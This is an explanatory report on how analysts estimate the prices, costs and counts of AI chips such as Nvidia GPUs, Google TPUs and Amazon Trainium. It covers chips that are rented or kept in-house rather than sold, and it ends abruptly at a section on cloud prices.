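# Estimating the cost of frontier AI compute when chips are rented rather than sold

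## What is the price of compute, and why does it disappear when chips are not sold?

Training a large AI model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Developers do it on accelerators, or AI chips, which are processors built to carry out many simple multiplications and additions at once. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). Google designs the tensor processing unit (TPU), and Amazon has the Trainium line. "Compute" means both this hardware and the amount of calculation it delivers, and it is the largest expense in AI development. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), chips and computing time make up 54% to 62% of total spending at the leading AI companies for which a breakdown exists. Epoch AI is a research group that tracks trends in AI and is the source of much of the public data on chip prices.

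Some AI chips have roughly known prices. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's flagship chip cost $5,700 at its release in 2016, and its 2022 successor, the H100, cost $34,000. But Google keeps most of its TPUs for its own use or rents them out by the hour, and many developers who rely on Nvidia chips own few of them and rent the rest under private contracts. In these cases, outsiders can't see a price for the chip, so they have to impute one, which means calculating it from other data.

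Several groups want to know the price of compute. Trend analysts divide a chip's performance by its price to measure how quickly compute is getting cheaper. Researchers who estimate the cost of training a model need the price of the chips to work out what share of it one training run used up. Designers of export controls want to know what a restricted country would have to pay for a given amount of computing power, and whether the chips it can still legally buy are a good substitute for the banned ones.

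### From the factory to the training run

"Price" can mean several different amounts, and following one chip through the whole process helps show where each arises.

A chip designer sends a factory files that describe the chip's physical layout, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the policy think tank IAPS. For nearly every leading AI chip, the factory belongs to TSMC of Taiwan. TSMC makes the logic die, the silicon that does the calculating, and packages it with high-bandwidth memory, a fast and expensive type of memory from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron. The total cost of the parts is called the bill of materials. Epoch AI includes the logic die, the packaging, the memory and smaller items such as the board and final assembly, but excludes the equipment around the chip. For Nvidia's B200, a flagship chip that reached customers in late 2024, Epoch AI estimates a total of about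 $6,400, with a range of $5,700 to $7,300.

Nvidia sells the chip for several times that sum. If it earns a gross margin of 75% to 80% (the share of the selling price that remains after production costs), a chip with $6,400 of parts sells for about $25,000 to $32,000. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, gave a range of $30,000 to $40,000 in March 2024. The purchase price is what an outside buyer pays, including the designer's profit. The difference between the purchase price and the bill of materials also pays for years of design work and for Nvidia's software, so $6,400 is not the full cost of a B200.

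In-house accelerators are chips that a company designs mainly for its own data centers and cloud customers. The company usually hires a design partner to turn the design into a finished chip and have it manufactured. Google designs the high-level architecture of its TPU, while Broadcom, an American chip company, does the detailed physical design, orders the chips from TSMC and sells them to Google. Amazon's chip unit, Annapurna Labs, gets support on Trainium from Marvell and Alchip, according to Epoch AI. The price the company pays its partner is the procurement cost. It covers the parts and the partner's profit but includes no profit for the designer, because the designer is the buyer. The company then uses the chips itself or rents them to cloud customers, so there is usually no later sale price.

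A bare chip is of little use, whoever designed it. Most buyers of the B200 get it in a rack of 72 GPUs, the GB200 NVL72, which also contains ordinary processors and networking equipment. Among the estimates Epoch AI collects for this rack, the research firm SemiAnalysis puts it at $3.2 million to $3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 per GPU, while analysts at the bank HSBC put it at $2.6 million, or $36,000 per GPU. A large training run needs many racks and more networking to connect them. The acquisition cost is the full up-front cost of the chips, servers and networking for the run, but not the building. No single run wears all this hardware out, so analysts also calculate an amortized cost, the share of the acquisition cost that one run uses up. In the simplest version, a run that occupies its chips for three months of a four-year working life uses up a sixteenth.

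Many developers know the price of compute only as rent, usually charged per chip-hour, meaning one accelerator for one hour. If the hardware costs $44,000 to $49,000 per GPU and lasts three to six years, the lifespan Epoch AI considers likely, the purchase price works out to roughly $0.84 to $1.86 for each hour of that lifespan. The rent has to cover that plus electricity, the building, staff, hours when no customer wants the chip, and the cloud company's profit. Cloud companies publish a list price per chip-hour, but large customers negotiate contract prices privately.

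### Four channels

How much of this an outsider can see depends on the way in which the chip reaches its user. There are four main channels.

| Channel | Examples | What the parties know | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open sale | Nvidia, AMD | Buyer and seller know the purchase price | Press reports, analysts' estimates, company revenue |
| Rental of sold chips | Nvidia chips at Microsoft, Oracle or CoreWeave | The cloud company knows the purchase price; its customer knows only the contract price | List price per chip-hour, plus the reports on purchase prices |
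| Rental of in-house chips | Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium | The owner and its design partner know the procurement cost; the customer knows only the contract price | List price per chip-hour |
| Internal use | Most of Meta's MTIA and Microsoft's Maia | The owner and its design partner know the procurement cost | No price |

Chips can be sold openly without having a public price. Epoch AI thinks that an eight-chip server that Nvidia launched in 2020 at $199,000 may have been its last flagship AI product with a suggested retail price. Since then, public information about prices has come from press reports, analysts' estimates and occasional remarks from the company. In late 2025, Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, disclosed that the company had sold 4 million GPUs of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI instead estimated about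 $126 billion from Nvidia's quarterly revenue, which gives an average closer to $30,000. The two averages differ by about a fifth, perhaps because of rounding or because Nvidia bills some server parts along with its chips, even though this is probably the best-documented price in the market. Buyers also pay different amounts for the same product. Apple reportedly paid $3.7 million to $4 million for each rack of the newer GB300 type, which HSBC estimated at $3 million. Analysts have published less about the prices of AMD, the other American company that sells accelerators openly.

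The buyers of these chips are often not the users. Hyperscalers, the very large general cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, buy Nvidia chips and rent many of them out. So do neoclouds, newer firms such as CoreWeave that mainly rent out AI chips. A developer who rents from them pays an hourly rate and may never learn the purchase price, and outsiders may not even know how many chips the developer uses. Epoch AI estimates the number for OpenAI from electricity. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* illustrates the method with invented figures. Suppose that OpenAI added 100 megawatts of capacity in a year when Nvidia sold equal numbers of a 1,500-watt chip and a 1,000-watt chip. The capacity then splits 60 to 40 between the two types, which gives 40,000 chips of each. This assumes that OpenAI's mix of chips resembles the mix that Nvidia sold to everybody. Converting the number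 of chips into dollars still requires assuming a price.

When a company rents out its in-house chips instead of selling them, there is no purchase price because no outside customer has bought one. Analysts can instead estimate what Google pays for its TPUs from the cost of the parts and Broadcom's profit margin. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses the price customers paid for Nvidia and AMD chips, but for TPUs it uses the estimated amount Google paid its supply partners. Epoch AI calls this a fair comparison as long as Google is the only direct customer for TPUs. It is fair as a measure of what the owners spent, but it is a rather poor guide to what the chips would sell for, because the Nvidia figure includes the designer's profit and the TPU figure does not. That profit is large. Epoch AI estimates that the parts for all Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon accelerators cost about $53 billion in 2025,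 while Nvidia alone took in $111 billion from its compute products between February and October of that year.

When a company uses its chips only internally, outsiders see no price. Meta first used its MTIA chips to rank and recommend content, and Microsoft uses its Maia 200 to run models behind products such as Microsoft 365 Copilot. Public figures for such chips are often in units of electric power. According to Constellation Research's *Broadcom sees Q3 revenue growth of 84%*, Broadcom has told investors that Meta's first order comes to 1 gigawatt of chips and networking, with deliveries from the second half of 2027. Internal-only use is still small, and Epoch AI leaves Meta's and Microsoft's chips out of its count because the two companies produce far fewer than Google and Amazon do. Microsoft is now courting outside customers for Maia, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models,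 has reportedly discussed renting it, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*. OpenAI now has an in-house chip too, which Broadcom began to ship in the summer of 2026, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*.

### How many chips there are, and who owns them

To add up chips of different kinds, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. Epoch AI divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's rate. Google's seventh-generation TPU has about 2.3 times the H100's rate, so a million of these TPUs count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion works best for training. When companies run finished models for users, memory often limits speed, so chips with the same rating can perform quite differently.

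*Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, published when Epoch AI opened its sales dataset, gives a world total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers as China places three*, reports a later Epoch AI finding that the largest data centers, about 60 sites, represented about 12 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, or roughly 27% of all deployed AI compute. Those two numbers imply a world total of about 44 million, but this estimate is rough because some of the sites were still under construction.

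In-house chips make up a large and growing share of AI compute. Josh You, in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of its 2026 fiscal year, about 65% more than in the quarter before. Their combined computing power rose faster, doubling to 2 million H100-equivalents, because the newer chips are more powerful. This is far above the pace of the whole market, where the computing power that all designers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or about 25% a quarter (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The doubling may not last, since a company benefits from switching to a new generation of chips only once per generation.

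Google does not disclose how many TPUs it has. Amazon has published a count of 1.4 million for Trainium2, the second generation of its chip. Epoch AI bases its estimate of Trainium volumes mainly on Amazon's own disclosure, but has less confidence in its Trainium figures than in those for any other designer. Amazon's count also does not show what it paid for the chips.

These counts depend on estimated prices. Epoch AI divides Nvidia's accelerator revenue by an estimated average price per chip. For the TPU, it divides an estimate of Google's payments to Broadcom by an imputed price. An estimated price that is 20% too high therefore produces a count that is about 17% too low. Nvidia's own statements allow a check on the size of such errors. Epoch AI's model gives 2.54 million GPUs of the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, through October 2025, about 15% fewer than the 3 million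 Huang disclosed. Google has made no comparable statement, so the TPU figures cannot be checked this way.

Ownership is harder to establish than total output because companies rarely disclose their purchases. Meta was an exception in January 2024, when it announced a plan to buy 340,000 Hopper GPUs that year, but it never confirmed that it had done so. Epoch AI therefore combines Nvidia's remarks about its largest customers with analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending. It estimates that in 2025 Microsoft accounted for 21% of Nvidia's data center revenue, Meta for about 13%, Amazon and Google for about 9% each, and Oracle for 7% to 8%. Oracle's figure is the least certain because few analysts have covered its purchases. The figures for Amazon and Google are also somewhat uncertain because both companies report a single capital spending total that includes their in-house chips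 and, in Amazon's case, its warehouses.

Nvidia's chips supplied over 66% of the world's AI computing capacity by the end of 2025, but Google owned the most compute, thanks to its TPUs. Epoch AI estimates that Google spent only about $12 billion to $13 billion on TPU chips that year. This spending looks modest partly because Google mainly uses TPUs, for which no outsider had yet paid a purchase price.

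### What developers disclose about their hardware

Pricing the chips used to train a model requires knowing which chips they were. In *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) examined the 4,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, as of early May 2026. They used an automatic classifier to search each model's description page, research paper and code repository for signs of the training hardware, such as a mention of CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. For more than 40% of the models, they found none. They identified Nvidia hardware for 1,581 of the 3,876 models in their final count.

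The true rate of disclosure may be lower still, because a mention of CUDA can come from instructions for running a model and doesn't necessarily mean that its developer trained it on Nvidia chips. The sample also consists of models that anyone can download, while the most expensive training runs mostly produce closed models. For closed models, Ríos and colleagues use Epoch AI's database of notable models, which lists training hardware for only 38% of the closed ones. Some of these entries come from third parties, so developers themselves have disclosed the hardware for even fewer. News reports and company announcements link both Anthropic and OpenAI to Nvidia chips, TPUs and Trainium, but neither company discloses which chips trained which model or in what proportions. Anyone estimating the cost of one of their models therefore has to guess which chips trained it before guessing the price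 of those chips.

### Google begins to sell

Until 2026, outside customers could only rent TPUs through Google Cloud, as The Decoder noted. On an earnings call on April 29 of that year, Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, announced that Google would supply TPUs to a "select group of customers in their own data centers" (9to5Google, 2026). SemiAnalysis had told its clients in 2025 that outside sales were coming and that Anthropic would be one of the large buyers.

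In July Google included sales of TPUs to third parties in its cloud revenue for the first time, though it still kept most of its TPUs for itself (Ghoshal, 2026, *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*). Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, later told investors that the company now makes money from TPUs through rentals in its own cloud, sales of systems for customers' data centers, and a joint venture with the investment firm Blackstone. By the end of October TPU systems were "a meaningful contributor" to Google Cloud's revenue growth (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*).

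These sales have not given the TPU a public purchase price. Kurian said in October that "we are selling much more than just a chip", and customers pay for the hardware, system software and compilers together as one system. Google and a few customers know what that system costs, but an outsider who learned the total would still have to decide how much of it to assign to the chip. Analysts have the same problem with Nvidia's racks, but they can check their result against estimates for the chip alone.

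Forecasts give a first idea of how far apart the two TPU prices may be. IEEE ComSoc reports that in August Brian Nowak, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, predicted that Google would sell 3.2 gigawatts of TPU systems in 2027 for $84 billion, or about $26 billion per gigawatt, at a gross margin of 30%. On those numbers, a customer would pay Google about 1.4 times what the system costs Google to supply. For a B200, the purchase price is at least four times the cost of the parts. The two ratios are not strictly comparable, because Google's costs include Broadcom's profit and cover whole systems, and Nowak's figure is a prediction about deals that mostly have not happened.

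The sales will also change the public data. Epoch AI's current TPU price is the amount Google pays its partners, but Epoch plans to replace it with an average over all TPU customers. That average could rise because TPUs have become more expensive, or merely because Google has sold a larger share of them to outsiders.

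## How can the cost of a chip that was never sold be estimated?

Google has never said what it pays for a TPU, so analysts have estimated the cost in four ways: from the price of a similar GPU, from the cost of manufacturing a GPU, from the cost of the TPU's own parts, and from Google's total spending on TPUs. For TPU v4, which Google released in 2021, the estimates range from about $2,200 to about $12,100. Some of that gap exists because the method based on GPU prices estimates what a TPU would have sold for, while the method based on the TPU's parts estimates what Google paid.

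### Starting from a similar GPU

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, needed a cost for the TPU because Google had trained some of the models in their study on it. One of their two approaches was to price the TPU as if Google had sold it in competition with Nvidia:

TPU price = GPU price × (TPU performance ÷ GPU performance) × date adjustment

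Performance means the chip's peak rate of calculation. The date adjustment is needed because a dollar buys more performance every year. Cottier and colleagues used a growth rate of 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, or about 38%. If a TPU came out a year after the GPU, its estimated price is divided by 1.38. If it came out a year before, its estimated price is multiplied by 1.38.

The A100, Nvidia's flagship before the H100, is the natural comparison for TPU v4. It sold for $15,000 in 2020 and $12,500 in 2022, so the midpoint of $13,750 is a reasonable price for 2021. TPU v4 has about 88% of the A100's peak computing rate, which gives the $12,119 reported by Cottier and colleagues. They treat this as a high estimate of Google's cost because a GPU's price includes Nvidia's markup.

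The estimate depends on which GPU the analyst compares the chip with and how old that GPU is. TPU v7, also called Ironwood, reached customers in late 2025. *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) puts its peak rate about 10% below that of the GB200, the version of the B200 that Nvidia puts in its racks. A GB200 costs $33,000 to $42,000 according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales data, so the TPU would be worth roughly $30,000 to $38,000. TPU v7 is also 2.3 times as fast as the H100, which launched at $34,000. That comparison gives $78,000, or about $28,000 after adjusting for three years of assumed progress. The two estimates are fairly close only because this adjustment removes almost two-thirds of the H100-based figure.

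One large sale allows a rough test of the GPU comparison. Patel and colleagues report that Anthropic agreed to buy 400,000 TPU v7 chips from Broadcom, in finished racks, for about $10 billion, or $25,000 per chip. Nvidia's GB200 racks cost $44,000 to $49,000 per GPU. A TPU has 10% less performance, so by this comparison it should cost $40,000 to $44,000 in a rack, which is 60% to 75% more than Anthropic's price. Anthropic may have received an unusually good price because it is such a large customer. But there is reason to expect a discount for other buyers too, because the outside software for TPUs is less mature than Nvidia's and buyers have to spend engineering time making up the difference. The GPU comparison therefore probably overstates the market value of a TPU, and it overstates Google's own cost by much more.

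### Scaling the manufacturing cost of an H100

For a low estimate, Cottier and colleagues used the same formula but replaced the GPU's price with its manufacturing cost, which they put at $8,665 per GPU for a complete Nvidia H100 cluster. Multiplying this by 0.28, TPU v4's performance relative to the H100, and by 1.48, to adjust for its release more than a year earlier, gives about $3,600 per chip, including the server. Dividing by the ratio of server price to chip price, about 1.6, gives $2,203 for the TPU alone. They consider this too low because it leaves out research and development, the smaller production volumes of TPUs and the expense of designing the chip jointly with Broadcom.

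Cottier and colleagues combined the two figures, $2,203 and $12,119, by taking their geometric mean (the square root of their product), which is about $5,200. A geometric mean suits two estimates that differ by a large factor because it is the same factor away from each, here about 2.3. An ordinary average would have given about $7,200. The data don't show that Google's true cost lies at either midpoint, and they consider their TPU unit costs accurate only within a factor of four, compared with a factor of two for GPUs.

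The cost estimates for the four TPU generations all fall between about $5,000 and $5,500. This similarity is mostly a result of the formula rather than a finding about Google's costs. TPU v1, from 2015, has 5% of the H100's performance and a date adjustment of 10.66, while TPU v4 has 28% and 1.48, so the rise in performance and the fall in the adjustment nearly cancel. The adjustment for the oldest chip is also very uncertain. The 0.14 growth rate has a 90% confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.18, which gives adjustments from about 5 to 21 over the seven years between TPU v1 and the H100.

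### Adding up the parts

Epoch AI now estimates the cost of each TPU generation from that generation's bill of materials, with separate estimates for the logic die, memory, packaging and auxiliary items.

TSMC makes logic dies dozens at a time on a disc of silicon called a wafer. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip components data puts the median price of a wafer at $17,500 for TSMC's 5-nanometer process and $20,000 for the newer 3-nanometer process. Some dies are defective, and the share that works is the yield. If a $20,000 wafer produced 40 working dies, each would cost $500, but if it produced 25, each would cost $800. TSMC doesn't publish yields for particular chips, so Epoch AI assumes them based on die size and process.

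Memory generally costs $10 to $20 per gigabyte. TPU v7 carries 192 gigabytes, so its memory costs between $1,900 and $3,800, which could be more than half of the total. Epoch AI narrows this range with reported prices for each memory generation, but large buyers negotiate prices privately. It estimates packaging costs from TSMC's disclosures about packaging revenue and from reports on which customers get the capacity. A failed packaging attempt can also destroy the die and memory already attached, so an estimate that ignored these losses would be too low. The auxiliary items are the power-delivery hardware, the circuit board, assembly and testing.

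Google's procurement cost also includes Broadcom's profit:

price to Google = cost of parts ÷ (1 − Broadcom's gross margin)

Epoch AI estimates that the parts for a TPU v7 cost $4,600 to $5,500. If they cost $5,000 and the margin is 60%, the price would be $5,000 ÷ 0.4, or $12,500. Epoch AI's own median estimate of the price is $12,000, with a range of $9,800 to $14,700. It comes from a simulation that draws many combinations of costs and margins. The margins range from 50% to 65%, so the typical margin is slightly below 60%.

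The estimate for Amazon's chip rests on much less evidence. SemiAnalysis estimates that Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000 per chip, and Epoch AI uses that figure without a detailed model of its own. Epoch AI considers the figure plausible because Amazon does much of the design work itself and its design partners reportedly earn much less on Trainium than Broadcom earns on the TPU. For comparison, the B200, a more complex chip with twice the memory, costs around $6,400 to make.

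### The dispute over Broadcom's margin

The estimated price depends heavily on the assumed margin. If a chip's parts cost $5,000, a 50% margin gives a price of $10,000 and a 65% margin gives $14,300. Broadcom doesn't publish its margin on TPUs, and its executives' hints about it have changed over time.

In early 2024 Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, told investors that custom chips "can command margins similar to our corporate gross margin", which was about 75%. In 2025 the company said repeatedly that these chips had lower margins than its business as a whole, and hinted that their margins were also lower than those of its other semiconductors, which were in the middle to high 60s. UBS analysts estimated 55%. In early 2026, a questioner on an earnings call suggested 45% to 50%. Tan firmly rejected this and said that margins on AI chips would end up fairly consistent with those of the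 rest of the semiconductor business, which were 68% that quarter. Epoch AI reads this as a margin of 60% to 65%.

Tan has an obvious interest in reassuring investors, but he was answering a direct question on a public call, so his answer is reasonably good evidence against a margin below 50%. It is weaker evidence for any exact figure. Epoch AI lowered the top of its range for recent years from 70% to 65% in January 2026 after feedback from experts, according to its *Changelog*.

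Outside estimates of the price of TPU v7 differ. The Information, a technology news site, reported $12,000, and one analyst estimated $13,000. A semiconductor research firm estimated $8,000, although its figures for three earlier TPUs ($3,000, $6,000 and $4,000) agree closely with Epoch AI's. If Epoch AI is right about the cost of the parts, a price of $8,000 would leave Broadcom a margin of only 31% to 43%, below even the figure Tan rejected. The firm might have assumed cheaper parts, but at a 60% margin they would have to cost $3,200, about a third less than Epoch AI's estimate. The higher prices are more likely, though their agreement may be weaker evidence than it seems, since analysts of this industry often rely on the same few suppliers and reports.

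### Why the estimate for TPU v4 fell

The parts method puts TPU v4 at about $3,400, with a range of $2,700 to $4,500. The 2024 estimate was about 50% higher, at $5,200. That estimate included Nvidia's profit through the GPU price, but this does not seem to explain the difference, because Broadcom's margin is similar. With manufacturing costs of $2,203, the 2024 price implies a margin of 57%, which is within the range for Broadcom.

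The difference comes from the manufacturing cost. Epoch AI now estimates that the parts of a TPU v4 cost $1,100 to $1,500, far less than $2,203. Cottier and colleagues had started from a whole cluster and used a ratio of selling prices to remove everything except the chip. Nvidia marks up its GPUs much more than the rest of the server, so the GPU is a smaller share of the server's cost than of its price. A ratio of prices therefore overstates the chip's cost. Cottier and colleagues also cite an estimate by the investment bank Raymond James that an H100 costs Nvidia $3,320 to make. Multiplying that figure directly by 28% and then by 1.48 gives about $1,380 for a TPU v4, within Epoch AI's range.

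So the newer estimate is better supported, and two methods now give roughly the same manufacturing cost. But they don't confirm the $3,400 price, which also depends on the margin. For Broadcom's 2023 fiscal year, when TPU v4 was in production, Epoch AI uses a margin of 55% to 70%.

### Dividing spending by chips

Google doesn't disclose how much it spent on TPUs or how many it received, so analysts can't divide one by the other to get the cost per chip and must estimate it from the cost of the parts. Epoch AI takes the spending from Broadcom's accounts and divides it by the estimated price per chip to work out how many chips Google received.

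Broadcom reported $12.2 billion of AI semiconductor revenue for its 2024 fiscal year. This included networking equipment, but its executives have said that custom accelerators make up about 65% to 70% of the total, or $8 billion to $8.5 billion. The main customers for these accelerators were Google and Meta. Meta had to disclose its payments to Broadcom, about $987 million, because Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, sits on Meta's board. Subtracting that amount leaves about $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google.

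Epoch AI estimated Google's 2025 payments to Broadcom from Broadcom's AI semiconductor revenue, which was about $20 billion. Perhaps $13 billion of that came from custom accelerators, and Epoch AI assigned about 90% of the $13 billion to Google based on analysts' estimates, which gives roughly $12 billion. As a check, it assumed that Google's payments to Broadcom grew as fast as Google's total capital spending, about 75%, and got $12 billion to $13 billion. This check is loose because capital spending also pays for buildings and Nvidia chips.

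The disagreement over the price of TPU v7 therefore affects the chip count. At $12,000 each, $1 billion buys 83,000 chips, but at $8,000 it buys 125,000, which is 50% more. The error from mistaking which generation Google bought can be just as large. The table uses Epoch AI's median prices and the computing power per chip from its quarterly chip counts.

| TPU version | Cost of parts | Median price to Google | Chips per $1 billion | H100-equivalents per $1 billion |
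|---|---|---|---|---|
| v4 | $1,100–$1,500 | $3,400 | 294,000 | 41,000 |
| v5e | $950–$1,400 | $2,700 | 370,000 | 74,000 |
| v5p | $2,300–$2,900 | $6,000 | 167,000 | 77,000 |
| v6e | $1,600–$1,900 | $4,100 | 244,000 | 226,000 |
| v7 | $4,600–$5,500 | $12,000 | 83,000 | 194,000 |

A billion dollars of TPU v6e provides about three times as much computing power as a billion dollars of TPU v5e. In January 2026 Epoch AI concluded that Google switches to new TPU generations faster than Epoch AI had thought, and it revised its estimates of Google's production mix and margins. The revisions raised the estimated number of TPUs by 5% and estimated spending by 3%, but estimated computing power by 36%. Google publishes little about its production mix, so Epoch AI relies mainly on conversations with experts and on product announcements.

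The spending estimate is also getting harder because Broadcom now has more customers for its AI chips. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* puts Broadcom's AI semiconductor revenue at $16.7 billion for the third quarter of fiscal 2026, more than in the whole of 2024. According to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*, Tan said that shipments of TPUs to Google and Anthropic and of custom chips to OpenAI and Meta were all increasing. If custom accelerators still bring in two-thirds of the total, they account for about $11 billion a quarter, and an error of ten percentage points in Google's share changes the estimate by roughly 90,000 TPU v7 chips.

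Anthropic buys finished racks, which creates another problem. If Broadcom reports the full $25,000 per chip as accelerator revenue, dividing that revenue by $12,000 counts each chip about twice. CRN reported that Broadcom has also begun production shipments of a new generation, TPU 8i, and analysts will need a new estimate of its parts before they can convert revenue from it into chips.

### What company disclosures show about the estimates

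The H100 is the best chip for checking a price, because Huang's unit count and revenue for the Hopper generation give an average of $25,000. Both figures were round, though. If the true count was between 3.5 million and 4.5 million and the true revenue was between $95 billion and $105 billion, the average could be anywhere from $21,000 to $30,000.

Epoch AI's prices for the H100 and the closely related H200 fall within or near that range: $27,000 to $35,000 for 2023, when the chips were scarce, $25,000 to $32,000 for 2024, and $22,000 to $30,000 for 2025. Other reports vary more. CNBC wrote in March 2024 that analysts generally estimated $25,000 to $40,000, without distinguishing between chips and servers. Later that year, the *Financial Times* quoted SemiAnalysis as saying that Nvidia sold the chips for $20,000 to $23,000.

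Epoch AI's count agrees with Huang's partly because Epoch adjusted its price assumptions to fit Nvidia's disclosure. In January 2026 it found an error in its code that had made its estimates of Nvidia's prices higher than intended. Correcting the error pushed its count of H100s and H200s above the number Nvidia had disclosed, so it raised its price assumptions slightly and ended up with almost the same count as before. This is a sensible use of the disclosure, but the count can't also serve as an independent test of the prices.

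When tested on the H100, the parts method gives a price that is much too low. With parts of $3,320 and Nvidia's company-wide gross margin of about 75%, the formula gives about $13,300. The real price was nearly twice that, which implies a margin of about 87%. A company's average margin can be a poor guide to the margin on its best product, and an estimate of parts may also leave out costs that the company's accounts include. The method is more accurate for the B200, where its estimate of $25,000 to $32,000 overlaps the bottom of Huang's range. The error for the TPU is probably smaller than for the H100, because the evidence on Broadcom concerns custom chips in particular. But the formula's price was too low for both Nvidia chips.

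Amazon's disclosure tested a different step, the chip count. Without an official number, Epoch AI estimated the Trainium2 total from two data centers that Amazon runs for Anthropic, in New Carlisle, Indiana, and Madison, Mississippi. Satellite images and Amazon's statements suggested that about a million chips were operating there at the end of 2025. To get the total, Epoch AI had to guess what share of Anthropic's chips were at these sites and what share of all Trainium2 chips Anthropic used.

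In early January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had about 2.5 million of the chips. Later that month, it noted in its data table that it was "relatively confident" the total exceeded 2 million. Amazon announced in February that it had 1.4 million, and Epoch AI adopted that figure in March. The original estimate was about 1.8 times too high, and at $4,000 per chip, the correction lowered Amazon's estimated spending by about $4.4 billion.

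The count of chips at the two sites may well have been accurate. If so, the sites held more than 70% of all Trainium2 chips, and the mistake was to assume that many more were elsewhere. Epoch AI has since published a version of the calculation with explicit ranges for the two shares. Its central estimate is 1.9 million, with a range of 1.3 million to 2.7 million, and the true figure is near the bottom of that range. Amazon's announcement is also ambiguous, because it said the chips had "landed", which could mean delivered or already running.

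### From a chip to a cluster

Cottier and colleagues used two multipliers to get from the price of a chip to the acquisition cost of a cluster. The first, for the server, is the price of Nvidia's eight-GPU machine divided by eight times the price of a single GPU. It was 1.54 for the P100, 1.69 for the V100 and 1.66 for the A100, and they used an average of 1.64 for other chips, including TPUs. The second, for the network between servers, is based on an estimate that the network makes up 19% of the cost of an H100 cluster, which gives a multiplier of 1/0.81, or about 1.23.

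For TPU v7, this gives $12,000 × 1.64 × 1.23, or about $24,200 per chip. Anthropic's $25,000 is close to this but doesn't confirm it, because the price of a finished rack includes the seller's profit and probably leaves out much of the network between racks. Without the 1.23 networking multiplier, Google's estimated cost is $19,700, so Anthropic paid about 27% more than the estimate for comparable equipment. The difference could be profit, or the server multiplier could be too low for TPUs.

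The server multiplier is open to doubt because it makes the cost of the server rise in proportion to the price of the chip, even though a cheap accelerator also needs processors, memory, boards and power supplies. It adds about $16,600 of other equipment to a $26,000 H100 but only about $2,600 to a $4,000 Trainium2. The ratio varies even among Nvidia's products, and a cost breakdown of the H100 server implies about 1.4. Cottier and colleagues give the multiplier a 90% range of 1.3 to 2.1, which puts TPU v7 between $19,200 and $31,000. The networking figure is uncertain too. Another expert told Cottier and colleagues that networking made up 10% to 20% of the cost of A100 clusters, and Google connects its TPUs with its own design, which Patel and colleagues describe as cheaper than most alternatives.

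### What the estimates leave out

Epoch AI's components data excludes storage, cooling, power delivery, buildings, land and operating costs, according to its *FAQ*. The two multipliers were not meant to cover these costs either. Cottier and colleagues also left out interest on money borrowed to buy the hardware.

The most important cost missing from all the public estimates is the owner's own design work. Broadcom's margin covers its own engineers, but Google also employs people who design the chip's architecture and write the software that makes it usable. The added cost per chip depends on volume. If Google spent a hypothetical $1 billion designing a generation, that would add $1,000 to each chip in a run of a million and $10,000 to each in a run of 100,000.

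This omission also makes in-house chips hard to compare. Trainium2, at $4,000, looks about as expensive as TPU v6e, at $4,100. But Amazon does more of the design itself, so it pays in salaries for some of the work that Google pays for through Broadcom's margin. The estimates therefore understate the true cost of Trainium2 by more than that of the TPU, though nobody outside Amazon knows by how much.

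### Procurement cost or market value

An accurate estimate of what Google pays Broadcom would still be the wrong number for some purposes. SemiAnalysis' *Internal vs external TCO* distinguishes a chip's hourly cost to the company that designed it from its hourly cost to an outside customer, which includes the designer's profit. The internal cost describes Google's own economics, while a customer choosing between a TPU and a B200 needs the external cost. Epoch AI compares procurement costs for in-house chips with purchase prices for the rest, and acknowledges that this makes the in-house chips look cheaper by comparison.

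Procurement cost, plus design work where possible, is the right measure of how much cash Google spent on the hardware for a model. The argument for using market value instead is opportunity cost, meaning what the owner gives up by using the chip itself. This was hard to apply when nobody outside Google could buy a TPU, although Google could still have rented the chip out. It has become more relevant since TPU v7. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) describes v7 as the first generation with which Google competes for other companies' AI workloads through both outright sales and rentals. If customers would take every chip Google can make, Google gives up a sale for each one it keeps for training.

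The gap between the two targets depends on how much profit Google adds. SemiAnalysis puts the internal cost of TPU v7 at $1.03 per chip-hour. It doesn't state the external figure alongside, but its comparisons with Nvidia chips on both bases imply about $1.21, or 17% more. The percentage gap in hardware price must be larger, because the hourly figures also include running costs such as electricity, which Google's profit on the sale doesn't affect. It is still much smaller than the gap between Epoch AI's $12,000 and the $30,000 to $38,000 that a comparison with the GB200 suggests.

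## What do published cloud prices tell us?

Google publishes the hourly prices it charges cloud customers for TPUs. An analyst could work backward from that rent to the value of the chip, but it is difficult to decide which rent to use. Published prices for an H100, for example, range from under $3 to about $11 an hour, depending on the provider and the terms.

### What a customer gets for the hourly price

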